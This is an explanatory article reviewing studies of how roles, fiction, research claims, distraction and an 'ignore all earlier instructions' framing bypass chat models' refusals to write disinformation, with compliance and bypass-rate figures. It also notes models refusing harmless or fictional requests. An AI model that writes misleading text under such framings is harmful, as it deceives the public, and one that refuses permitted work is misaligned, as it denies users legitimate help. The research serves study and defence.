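# How prompt wording gets safety-tuned chat models to write misleading text

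## What does safety tuning teach a chat model, and what counts as misleading text?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline some requests, including requests for disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The training works unevenly. A model may decline a plain request for an article claiming that sunscreen causes cancer, then write much the same article when the request adds a role, a story or a stated purpose. Since at least 2023, researchers have measured this by sending models requests in several wordings and counting how many replies contain the false text. Interpreting those counts requires some knowledge of how chat models learn to refuse requests and what the researchers count.

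### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name, then continued with state governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, stopped after a two-sentence answer.

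The developer then does instruction tuning, which continues the next-token training on example conversations where a good answer follows each request. The network learns the question-and-answer format, and where the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals, it learns that pattern too.

In the standard recipe for preference training that Lambert describes, the model writes several replies to a prompt, people or another model compare the whole replies and mark which they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then makes the chat model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly and less likely to write those it scores low. If the judges prefer a refusal whenever a request is harmful, the chat model will refuse such requests more often. Safety tuning is the part of this training that teaches a model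 to decline harmful requests or soften its replies to them. It changes how likely the model is to give one reply over another, in the same network that handles ordinary requests.

Chat models are taught separately to follow instructions and to refuse them, and early developers taught only the first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. The researchers let the model produce harmful or dishonest text if a user asked for it, and left refusals for later work. They also warned that a model that follows its user's intentions better is easier to misuse, for instance to generate convincing misinformation.

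Most companies do not publish how much of a model's training goes to refusals, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of the same name, does. It lists 89,642 safety prompts among the 2,268,468 in the instruction-tuning stage of the 7B Think version, or about 4 percent. Mathematics and science have more than ten times as many. Another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the replies to the safety prompts, so Olmo learned to refuse largely by imitating them. Safety prompts made up about 6 percent of the preference stage, where the reply labeled "better" was the one from a stronger model. The reinforcement stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate domain for safety.

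Latif, Dailey and colleagues measured the effects of these stages in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026). They gave the released 7B versions the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test set, collected one reply per request, and had a judge model (Claude Haiku 4.5) label each reply safe or unsafe. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. After instruction tuning, the rate was 8.9 percent for the Think version and 3.0 percent for the Instruct version, which answers without a long written chain of reasoning. The rates for the finished models were 7.6 and 3.9 percent. On a second test set, AILuminate, the Instruct version's rate rose from 4.8 percent after instruction tuning to 9.8 percent at release. These figures cover harmful requests of every kind, and the base model's safe answers (61 percent) were probably largely rambling,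 not refusals. Still, the results suggest that a small number of copied examples produces most of the improvement in safety, and that later training with other aims can undo some of it.

### Refusals and system prompts

A refusal is a reply that declines to produce the requested text, sometimes with just a one-line apology. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual safety training as a yes-or-no decision based on the intent a prompt implies. The paper's own method, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, scores the safety of the reply instead. Many replies neither fully refuse nor fully comply. A model may write a rebuttal of the false claim, or write the article and put a warning on top, and studies classify such replies differently.

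The developer of an application can also give the model instructions, called the system prompt, which it reads before the user's message and which the user normally does not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides the system prompt's role between "system" messages from OpenAI and "developer" messages from whoever built the application. OpenAI's fixed rules outrank its system messages, which outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. A tester's instructions therefore carry more authority in the system prompt than in a chat window. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* that clarifies, among other things, how a model should handle false premises.

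### The layers around the model

Safety tuning is one protection among several, and the others operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fairly full list of the company's protections. Separate models, called classifiers, monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation as they happen. When a classifier detects one, the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Staff can warn an account holder or close the account. Anthropic also summarizes activity across many conversations, because some misuse, including automated influence operations, may look harmful only when many conversations are viewed together.

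Filters of this kind vary in which falsehoods they cover. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the 13 risk categories of one filter model, Llama Guard 3 Vision. Two of them, defamation and incorrect information about electoral systems, directly concern falsehood. An invented story about a vaccine fits neither, though the category for specialized medical advice might cover it.

The layers also depend on how someone reaches the model. Someone who uses a consumer app gets the company's own system prompt, filters and account checks. A developer who connects to the model directly, through an API, writes the system prompt and does part of the policing. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises developers to warn, slow down or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules, and offers optional extra safety filters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats the company's promise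 never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, while the *Model Spec* only encourages outside developers to follow the same principle. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Olmo 3 and runs it at home gets only the tuned model.

A test of an app and a test through an API measure different things, even when the model has the same name. For example, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares its own tests with a benchmark from 2023. That year, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both ran GPT-4, but Copilot rejected every direct request for health disinformation and ChatGPT produced some. A reader who saw only one of these results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-4. The companies may have been running different versions of GPT-4, however,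 so the layers around the model may not explain the whole gap.

### Four kinds of misleading text

Misleading text leads readers to believe something false. Four words for it are common in the literature, and one invented example can show how they differ. Suppose a river floods a town, and the waterworks tests the tap water and finds it clean.

- **Misinformation** is false or misleading content that someone passes on without meaning to deceive. A resident who has not heard about the tests warns her family that the water is poisonous.
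- **Disinformation** is such content with intent to deceive. A seller of bottled water, who has read the test results, posts the same warning.
- **Fake news** is invented content in the form of a news report. The seller sets the warning out as an article from a local newspaper that does not exist.
- **Paltering** is misleading people with statements that are each true. The seller advertises that forty residents had stomach trouble in the week after the flood, and leaves out that about forty have it every week.

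These terms overlap because they classify text by different features. Misinformation and disinformation differ in the writer's intent, while fake news is defined by its form and paltering by its method. Fake news is usually disinformation, and so is deliberate paltering.

Paltering is the hardest kind of misleading text to measure. Modi and colleagues counted a reply as disinformation if it presented a false health claim as fact without correction or disclaimer. The rule is sensible for their topics, but the seller's advertisement would probably not count as disinformation under it, because every sentence in the advertisement is accurate.

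Developers' own categories don't settle what a tuned model should treat as misleading either. One of the safety collections in Olmo 3's training data is WildGuardMix. According to *WildGuard* (2024), it has two misinformation categories, "False or Misleading Information" and "Material Harm by Misinformation", with 5,566 training prompts between them. About 2,000 of those are adversarial, so the collection does contain disguised requests. But *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), which compares the categories of many safety systems, found no published definition for either. OpenAI's October 2025 rule on political persuasion does not follow the four kinds at all. It lets a model write a persuasive speech for a candidate when the audience is the general public, but forbids a letter, true or false, that plays on one neighbor's insecurities to turn him against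 the mayor.

### Why the text does not show the intent

Four people could use the same invented newspaper article about the poisoned water, word for word, for different purposes. The seller could use it as propaganda, a satirist as a parody of local journalism, a novelist as a clipping that a character finds, and a computer scientist as training data for a program that detects false news.

Computer scientists had a chat model write false text for research in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-3.5-turbo to produce 43,272 texts from genuine news items, some faithful paraphrases and others deliberately false. GPT-3.5-turbo refused to write the false ones until the researchers assigned it a role. They discarded texts that did not fit their label and used the remaining 27,667 to test detectors. Their purpose was to fight disinformation, but nothing in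 the false articles distinguishes them from ones a propagandist might have requested.

Modi and colleagues attribute the intent behind misleading text to the person who exploits the model, not to the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec*, some misuse, such as spam and scams, is hard to prevent through the model's behavior because the violations "are about how content is used after it is generated", and OpenAI handles it mainly at the level of the whole system. For illicit activity more broadly, the model should refuse when a user reveals a bad purpose, even if it would otherwise have given the same information, and should generally assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear. The model can therefore judge intent only from signs in the conversation, most of which the user chooses.

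Purpose may matter less than this suggests. The novelist's clipping can circulate outside the novel, and a reader who sees it online may stop drinking tap water whatever the author intended. That is a good reason to judge the text as well as the request, as some filters do. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades misinformation on four levels of risk, from educational discussion of a rumor at the lowest to authentic-looking material that spreads false news at the highest. Such a scale can distinguish an essay about the water rumor from the article itself, but not the novelist's copy of the article from the seller's.

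### Bypass and missing barrier

When a reworded prompt gets a model to write a false article, the rewording may have bypassed a barrier, meaning that the model refuses the plain request but fulfills the reworded one. Or the barrier may be missing, in which case the model fulfills the plain request too and the rewording was unnecessary. InstructGPT in 2022 lacked a barrier by design. A barrier may also be missing because the tuning never covered the topic or because later training removed it.

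Modi and colleagues tested consumer apps on 27–30 November 2025 with 30 direct requests for health disinformation, 30 that gave the model a character to play and 30 that asked for fiction. Gemini 3.0 Pro produced disinformation for none of the direct requests, all 30 of the character requests and 28 of the fiction requests, so the character and fiction wording bypassed its refusals almost every time. Grok 4 produced disinformation for 19 of the 30 direct requests, so those 19 needed no bypass.

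The compliance rate (the share of requests for misleading text that a model fulfills) hides this difference if a study reports it for reworded prompts alone. On the fiction prompts Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, Copilot with GPT-5 and Meta AI with Llama 4 look much alike, at 28, 25, 25 and 24 out of 30. On the direct prompts they scored 0, 19, 14 and 14. A better measure of what the wording does would be

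bypass rate = requests refused plainly but fulfilled when reworded ÷ requests refused plainly

This requires a direct version of each reworded prompt. If the 30 fiction prompts and the 30 direct ones were paired this way, at most 14 of Copilot's 25 fiction successes could be requests that also worked directly, so at least 11 of the 16 requests that failed directly worked as fiction. For Grok, the character prompts succeeded only 10 times, against 19 for the direct ones, so all 10 might have worked without the character. Without the direct prompts for comparison, those 10 would have looked like successful bypasses.

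## When does a model refuse to write falsehoods at all?

In 2023, most chat models would write a false news article if a user simply asked for one. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, took 20 false narratives from fact-checkers, four each on COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, other health topics, US elections and regional affairs. They asked ten models for news articles supporting these narratives, without giving them a role or a cover story. Half of the requests contained only the narrative's title, and half added a paragraph of background. Each model produced 120 replies.

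Members of the research team read the replies of seven models. Falcon 40B refused 35 of its 120 requests and attached a disclaimer to another 11 articles. ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) refused 3 and attached a disclaimer to 12. The other five, among them GPT-3 Davinci and Vicuna 33B, did neither. GPT-4 read the replies of three models added to the study late, and counted 42 refusals by Llama-2 70B, one by GPT-4 itself and none by Mistral 7B. GPT-4's counts are rough. For Falcon, it found 17 refusals and 52 disclaimers, while the human readers found 35 and 11.

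The models were most likely to dispute well-known hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and more likely to agree with the regional stories. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training data about the regional stories to refute them. Including the paragraph of background also increased agreement with the false narrative. So the models' apparent caution in 2023 may have partly reflected how much training data they had about the hoaxes.

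### The effect of the words "fake news"

Later models refuse more often, but how often depends heavily on how the user describes the task. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) measured this with about 300,000 instructions in 22 languages, based on news from 34 regions. For each instruction, the researchers took a real article from 2020 or 2021 and had GPT-5 choose a motive for distorting it: money, political influence, the standing of a social group or readers' emotions. GPT-5 then wrote an instruction in the region's language to rewrite the article with invented details that serve the motive. One example turns a report on a strong Irish rugby team into a story about a team near collapse. Native speakers checked the instructions in the test set. Because the researchers planned to release the data, they left out countries with laws against fake news and countries at risk of unrest,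 so most of the 34 regions are wealthy.

Nine models received the instructions in three conditions. In the first, the instruction stood alone and described the distortion wanted. In the second, an added sentence openly named the task as generating fake news. In the third, the researchers attached one of five framings to the instruction:

- a role for the model to play
- an order to ignore all earlier instructions
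- a claim that the task belongs to academic research
- a prohibition that invites the model to describe the article it must not write
- 512 tokens of unrelated news, meant to distract the model from its safety training.

The body of the paper describes the role as a news writer, but the appendix includes characters with openly bad motives, such as a propagandist.

The table gives compliance rates in percent, with the mean harm score of the resulting articles in parentheses. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the paper in March 2026, so the GPT-5 tests took place between those dates.

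| Model | Distortion described | Named as fake news | With a framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2 (2.9) | 10.2 (3.3) | 75.3 (2.6) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.3 (2.7) | 11.8 (3.1) | 76.1 (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 (3.1) | 12.5 (3.5) | 77.6 (3.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 64.1 (2.4) | 13.7 (2.8) | 82.0 (2.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 67.5 (2.5) | 15.2 (2.4) | 84.9 (2.4) |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.9 (2.3) | 16.9 (2.6) | 79.4 (2.4) |
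| Qwen3 4B | 69.2 (2.1) | 19.4 (2.4) | 86.3 (2.3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.6 (2.2) | 18.6 (2.4) | 78.0 (2.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 (2.1) | 20.3 (2.2) | 85.2 (2.2) |

Adding a label that named the task cut GPT-5's compliance from 51.2 to 10.2 percent, and the other eight models showed a similar drop. Even without the label, the instruction was to fabricate details that contradict the source. The models are unlikely to have missed the falsehood entirely, since classifiers trained on the open-weight models' internal activations could often tell the false articles from the real ones. A more plausible explanation is that the label is closer than the longer description to the requests that safety tuning taught the models to decline.

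The researchers added the framings to the unlabeled instruction, so the right baseline is GPT-5's 51.2 percent compliance with that instruction alone, not 10.2 percent. The framings raised compliance to 75.3 percent, an increase of 24.1 points. GPT-5 had refused 48.8 percent of requests without a framing, so the bypass rate, the share of those refusals that the framings overcame, is at least 49 percent. The same calculation gives at least 55 percent for both Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These are lower bounds, because some requests that worked alone may have failed once the researchers added a framing.

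The five framings had similar effects on GPT-5, ranging from 71.7 percent for the academic claim, the weakest, to 78.0 percent for the order to ignore earlier instructions, the strongest. Claude 4, which Kaneko and colleagues present as the safest of the nine models, had the lowest compliance only when the instruction stood alone. GPT-5's compliance was slightly lower in the other two conditions.

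Another experiment in the paper, which used three older prompts from Chen and Shu, makes the effect of the label harder to determine. One prompt openly asks for a piece of misinformation on a broad theme. GPT-5 complied with it about 42 percent of the time, which is 33.5 points below the rate for the framed instructions but four times the rate for requests labeled as fake news. Perhaps the word "misinformation" triggers fewer refusals, or perhaps GPT-5 objects less to inventing a story than to falsifying a real one. But GPT-5 complied only about 43 percent of the time with a prompt that asks for a piece of news and doesn't ask for anything false. It is hard to see why it would refuse more than half of those requests, and the comparison may be flawed.

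Some of the paper's detailed figures contradict its main results. Broken down by framing, Qwen3 30B's compliance rates range from 87.0 to 92.0 percent, which cannot average to the 79.4 percent in the main results. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar mismatch. If the breakdown is right, the abstract's maximum compliance rate of 86.3 percent is too low. The rates by motive also closely match the rates for the first four framings. For all nine models, the rate for each of the four motives is 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than the rate for the framing in the corresponding column. Two unrelated ways of dividing the data should not agree like this, so the paper's finding that political motives succeed most often is best set aside until someone explains the pattern.

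*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) also found the main contrast, and a larger one, in newer models with a different kind of misleading text. The task was to deflect attention from a claim by attacking the speaker, pointing to someone else's wrongdoing or changing the subject. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 refused 32.8 percent of plain requests and 99.9 percent of those that began with a stated intent to manipulate. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 37.6 to 66.2 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly refused at all, whatever intent the user stated.

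The label that affects refusals differs between models, however. Each plain request in Kanke's test named and defined the trick to use. When a neutral request asked for a deflection without naming the trick, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell to 2.0 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7's rose to 67.5 percent.

The four models refused about as often whether the claim was true or false, averaging 27.1 percent for true claims and 25.5 percent for false ones. Kanke concludes that refusals depend on the form of a request and hardly on its content. That is reasonable for deflection but does not directly apply to false news. Distracting people from the claim that the Earth is flat does them little harm, so a model that protected the truth would refuse more often when the claim was true. Claude Opus 4.7 did refuse more requests about true claims (54.3 percent) than about contested ones (38.7 percent), and in eight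 replies it gave the truth of the claim as its reason.

### Weighing refusals against harm

*JailNewsBench* also scores how harmful the articles are, which a refusal rate does not measure. The score averages eight ratings from three judge models. The ratings cover how far an article contradicts its source, how hard its claims are to check, how closely it follows the malicious instruction and how strongly it urges readers to act. They also cover the breadth of the possible harm, the size of the topic, the resemblance to professional news and the amount of opinion presented as fact. Each rating runs from 0 to 4, and the highest mean score is 3.5. The abstract gives this score as "3.5 out of 5", which understates how harmful the articles are.

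For GPT-5, the requests that succeeded least often produced the most harmful articles. Multiplying the compliance rate by the mean score gives the average harm per request, if a refusal counts as zero:

- distortion described: 0.512 × 2.9 ≈ 1.48
- named as fake news: 0.102 × 3.3 ≈ 0.34
- with a framing: 0.753 × 2.6 ≈ 1.96

The framings score higher on this measure because the extra compliance outweighs the weaker articles. Kaneko and colleagues describe the same trade-off, but they write that the labeled requests have the lowest harm scores for GPT-5, when in their results those requests have the highest.

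The same calculation changes the ranking of the models. With a framing, GPT-5 scores 1.96 and Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, scores 1.98. GPT-5 refuses more often, but its articles are more harmful when it complies. Gemini 2.5 has the worst score, 2.56, well above the scores of models that comply more often.

I would not put much weight on the exact products, though.

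These figures don't account for repeated attempts. GPT-5 fulfilled a tenth of the requests labeled as fake news, so if every attempt were independent, ten tries would produce at least one article roughly two-thirds of the time. In practice, refusals probably cluster on certain requests, but a user can also drop the label. The means also come from different sets of articles. The mean of 3.3 covers only the labeled requests that GPT-5 fulfilled, so it does not show that the label makes an article more harmful.

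Harmless text can also score points on the scale. An accurate, professional report on a pandemic would get top marks for the size of its topic and its resemblance to news, and would score about 1 overall. The compliance rate counts every reply that is not a refusal, so such a report would count in the product as a mild success. The product also does not account for garbled text, which made up 4.4 percent of GPT-5's replies to the plain instructions and 8.1 percent under the framings. Nor does it measure how many people would read an article or believe it.

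### Falsehoods without a label

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media. They used only claims that would do serious harm if widely believed and that an automated fact-check had not confirmed as true. The prompts never mentioned disinformation, the source of the claim or its accuracy, which people who spread propaganda have no reason to tell the model. The researchers counted a reply as compliance only if it kept the claim at full strength or made it stronger.

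In July 2026, compliance ranged from 9.0 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7 percent for Ministral 14B. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2 percent of requests, Kimi K3 with 25.3, GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 61.7 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with 63.8. Unlike in *JailNewsBench*, the most direct prompt worked best across the models. A cover story may add little when the plain request does not look suspicious.

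GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35.4 percent of its replies it removed most or all of the harmful part of the claim. This fits OpenAI's safe-completion training. A study that counted only refusals would have reported 100 percent compliance.

Low compliance can also come from a general reluctance to write about politics. Quelle and colleagues tested this with 50 true and uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70 percent of these, because it often added advice about journalism ethics that the judge model treated as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 95 percent. The difference in compliance between harmless and harmful claims is a fairer measure of whether a model can tell them apart. That difference was 61 points for Haiku, 51 for Sol and 5 for Ministral 14B. Haiku is still ahead of Sol on this measure,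 but by much less than in the headline figures.

DeepSeek V4 Flash refused for yet another reason, criticism of China. It complied with only 18 percent of requests to promote accurate claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, compared with 67 percent for foreign state propaganda and 96 percent for harmless claims.

Claude is cautious about state propaganda, but not about every falsehood. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which models had to write posts for 540 fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly refused 13 of them, Claude Opus 5 refused 3, and GPT-5.5 refused none. In the state media test, Sonnet 5 had produced a post only 20.1 percent of the time. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the harm the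 claims could do. Familiarity may also matter, as it seemed to in 2023, because a model can recognize a well-known propaganda line from its training data but not a newly invented claim.

### Regions and people

Familiarity might also explain why models' defenses are stronger for some countries than others. In *JailNewsBench*, false articles about US news had the lowest harm scores, and those about other English-speaking regions generally scored lower than the rest. The paper's abstract and its published record mistakenly describe the defenses for English and US topics as "significantly lower" than elsewhere. The abstract on the conference website has "significantly higher", which matches the results.

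Whether a model refuses can depend on which country the false claim is about. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, asked for articles about 440 false claims, changing the country, person or group in each. In English, Llama 3.3 70B complied with 65.6 percent of requests about the United States and 83.3 percent of those about Eswatini. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the model dates from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models. Across 195 countries, compliance tended to be higher where the UN's Human Development Index was lower, though the correlation was modest (about −0.35).

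Compliance depended more on the subject of the falsehood than on the country. For English requests, average compliance was 40.7 percent when the article was about a public figure, 57.5 percent for a political figure, 77.4 percent for a country and 87.5 percent for a religious group. Models may have learned to treat lies about a named person as defamation, but not lies about a whole population. Similarly, Kanke found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused plain requests for personal attacks far more often than plain requests for the other two tricks, though only the personal attacks named a target.

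It is less clear how much of the regional gap in *JailNewsBench* comes from language. When the researchers translated the articles and instructions into English, the harm scores changed little, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This suggests that the topic matters more than the language. But harm scores cover only the articles that the models did not refuse to write, so language may still affect refusals.

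### Is false news missing from the safety data?

Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the defenses are weak because safety datasets contain few examples of fake news. They had GPT-5 label each item in seven public datasets. It found 1,397 items about fake news, 17,558 about toxic content and 16,159 about social bias. The paper reports these as 0.33, 4.20 and 3.87 percent of 417,787 items, but the seven datasets add up to 517,787 items, so the correct shares are about 0.27, 3.39 and 3.12 percent. The error does not affect the ratio, which is roughly one item about fake news for every twelve or thirteen about toxicity.

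The shortage of fake news examples is mostly in the large datasets. Fake news makes up 0.26 percent of BeaverTails, which has 333,963 items. It makes up 6.73 percent of AdvBench, a 520-item set that researchers use to test attacks, more than ten times the share of toxic content. Newer training data may have better coverage. WildGuardMix alone has about four times as many misinformation prompts as the total number of fake news items GPT-5 found across all seven datasets, although its categories are broader than fake news.

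Safety filters have a similar gap. Khan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 42.6 percent of their English requests as unsafe, compared with 6.1 percent for its predecessor. They attribute most of the improvement to a new category for defamation.

To test whether the shortage weakens refusals, Kaneko and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the fake news instructions as requests for toxic or biased content, then compared the compliance rates. The differences range from −1.9 to −5.4 points. According to the paper, negative values mean that toxic and biased content is easier to obtain, which contradicts its conclusion that models refuse such content more often than fake news. The conclusion is probably right and the explanation of the signs mistaken, since subtracting the fake news rate from the other rate would give negative values if models complied more often with fake news requests.

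Even on that reading, the gap is small. Toxic content has about twelve times as many examples in these datasets, but it lowers GPT-5's compliance by only 4.9 points. Calling the task fake news lowers it by 41. If a shortage of examples were the main problem, toxic requests in the same detailed form should have been refused far more often.

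## How does a role or a story change the answer?

A framing changes what a request appears to be for, but not the text it asks for. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on detecting disguised requests, divides every prompt into a goal, which determines the task the model carries out, and a framing, which is how the prompt presents that goal. The distinction comes from research showing that people react differently to a treatment described as having 90 percent survival than to the same treatment described as having 10 percent mortality. According to the paper, in a bypass the framing changes how much weight each of the task's payoffs gets, while the payoffs themselves stay the same.

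Suppose someone wants a chat model to write an article claiming that sunscreen causes cancer. A respectable role, such as news editor or researcher, provides an honest reason for writing it. A story makes the request look like one for fiction, since a character in a novel can blame sunscreen for her melanoma without the novelist asserting it. Emotional tone has less effect, because politeness, rudeness or distress gives an impression of the person asking but doesn't give the article a new purpose.

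Most of the prompts that researchers have tested do several things at once. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a roleplay wrapper as a template that surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions on how to respond. The instructions may matter as much as the persona, so if a prompt gives the model a role and also orders it not to refuse, either could be the reason it complies. The researchers also matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and sent both with and without the wrapper. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether a wrapper changes how a model treats harmful requests or how it answers all requests. They counted harmful replies separately from non-refusals, because a model can accept a role and then write something harmless. The main studies of disinformation don't include matched harmless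 requests.

### Respectable jobs

The earliest reports concern GPT-3.5 in 2023. After many experiments with wording, Lucas and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo stopped refusing when they gave it the role of a news curator or news investigator. Without the role, it apologized and warned that fake news has real consequences. Neither job gives anyone a reason to falsify an article, and the researchers assigned the same kind of role when they wanted faithful paraphrases. They did not publish refusal rates with and without the role, so their observation shows that the role could work but not how often.

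*Lying Blindly* (Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo in April 2023 with plain and reframed requests for false claims about the war in Ukraine. In the reframed version, the system prompt described the model as an assistant that helps people understand disinformation, and the request asked it to describe what a fact-checker was doing. The false claims then appeared as examples from the fact-checker's honest work. In the ChatGPT web interface, the model refused every plain request and fulfilled every reframed one. Through the API, it also fulfilled every reframed request, but it refused the plain ones inconsistently, so the effect of the reframing is less clear there.

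They tried each prompt five times. Five successes out of five isn't conclusive, because a prompt that works only 55 percent of the time would produce that result about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). They got better evidence when they kept asking for more examples in the same conversation until they had over 300 claims. A second set concerned the Bucha massacre, which happened after the model's training data ended, and the model invented claims about it from little more than the name.

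All of these prompts contained the word "disinformation". Such an open label sharply lowered GPT-5's compliance in the later tests by Kaneko and colleagues, but it did not stop GPT-3.5 from complying here, perhaps because the role was someone who studies disinformation and so has to mention it.

Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), got a similar result in a 2025 experiment by giving a commercial model a marketing job. They report in an article for UTS that the model refused a plain request for disinformation about Australian political parties. They then presented the request as a simulation in which the model was a social media marketer working on general strategy. It wrote a campaign that falsely described the Labor Party's policy on superannuation (retirement savings) as a kind of inheritance tax, with posts for different platforms,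 a hashtag plan and image ideas. Tian and Rizoiu do not name the model or give a success rate, so the example does not show how often this method works.

### Politeness and distress

Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, tested whether polite requests make models more likely to write disinformation. They asked four OpenAI models for social media posts that Sam, an invented bad person who likes to spread disinformation, might write on 11 topics, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Each request had polite, neutral and impolite versions. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 also received a system prompt that described the model as either an AI assistant or a helpful AI assistant.

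Two of the researchers read all 19,800 posts and counted a post as a success if it contained any false or misleading information, even with a disclaimer. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 1,100 posts. The article appeared in April 2025, but the models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Model and role in the system prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (no system prompt) | 78 | 67 | 59 |
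| davinci-003 (no system prompt) | 90 | 86 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, neutral role | 94 | 77 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, helpful role | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-4, neutral role | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4, helpful role | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tone made a large difference to GPT-3.5-turbo in the neutral role and almost none in the helpful role, which suggests that a role can override tone. However, the article's methods section describes the helpful role only as a helpful assistant, while its results section describes a helpful assistant for researchers combating disinformation. If the second description is right, the role included a legitimate reason to write false examples, which could explain the high success rates better than helpfulness does.

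The three requests also differed in more than tone. The polite and neutral versions asked for an example of a post, which sounds a little like teaching material, while the impolite version complained about wasted time and demanded the post itself. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the impolite version after being instructed to make it unlikely to succeed. Because the experiment used only one sentence for each tone, it cannot separate the effect of rudeness from the effects of that sentence's other features, however many posts the models write. Every request also involved Sam, so the figures measure the effect of tone when added to a story, not to a plain request.

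In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person statement of distress in front of each of 512 harmful and harmless requests from existing safety tests. In the half they held back for validation, the share of harmless requests that got no real answer rose from 5.7 to 22.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2 to 21.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the model offered comfort and ignored the question. Llama still fulfilled none of the harmful requests, and Qwen's compliance with them rose only from zero to 0.5 percent.

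Distress made these two models less useful but not noticeably less safe. Both are small, and the harmful requests were not specifically for disinformation. Miao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which stressful text made models more likely to fulfill harmful requests. The effect of an emotional tone seems to vary with the model, the emotion and the wording, and the published figures give no general reason to expect politeness to make a current model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

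### Fiction and characters in tests of health disinformation

The longest series of comparable tests concerns health. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, began it in September 2023 with two false claims, that sunscreen causes skin cancer and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Their plain requests were already detailed. They named a group of readers and asked for a blog post with a striking title, testimonials from a doctor and a patient, and journal references that the model could make up.

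The researchers had two backup framings. In "fictionalization", they told the model that the text was for fictional purposes. In "characterization", they told it to act as a doctor who writes blogs and knows the claim is true, which combines a character, a respectable job and a false premise about the evidence. In both cases, they also told the model not to decline, and they sent the framing as a separate message before the request.

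Three of the five chatbots wrote most or all of the 40 requested posts without a role or a story. GPT-4 in ChatGPT wrote all 40, PaLM 2 in Google's Bard wrote 37 and Llama 2 in HuggingChat wrote 36. Claude 2, which the researchers used through a site called Poe, and GPT-4 in Microsoft's Copilot refused all 40 plain requests. Each also refused 40 fiction requests and 40 character requests. Claude 2 sometimes answered that it could not take on fictional roles or characters. Refusing all roles blocks these requests even if the model does not detect the false claim, but it also blocks requests from novelists.

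Menz and colleagues checked whether the refusals came from Poe rather than Claude 2. Claude 2 gave similar refusals on Anthropic's own site, and Llama 2 wrote disinformation through Poe, so the protection came from Claude 2.

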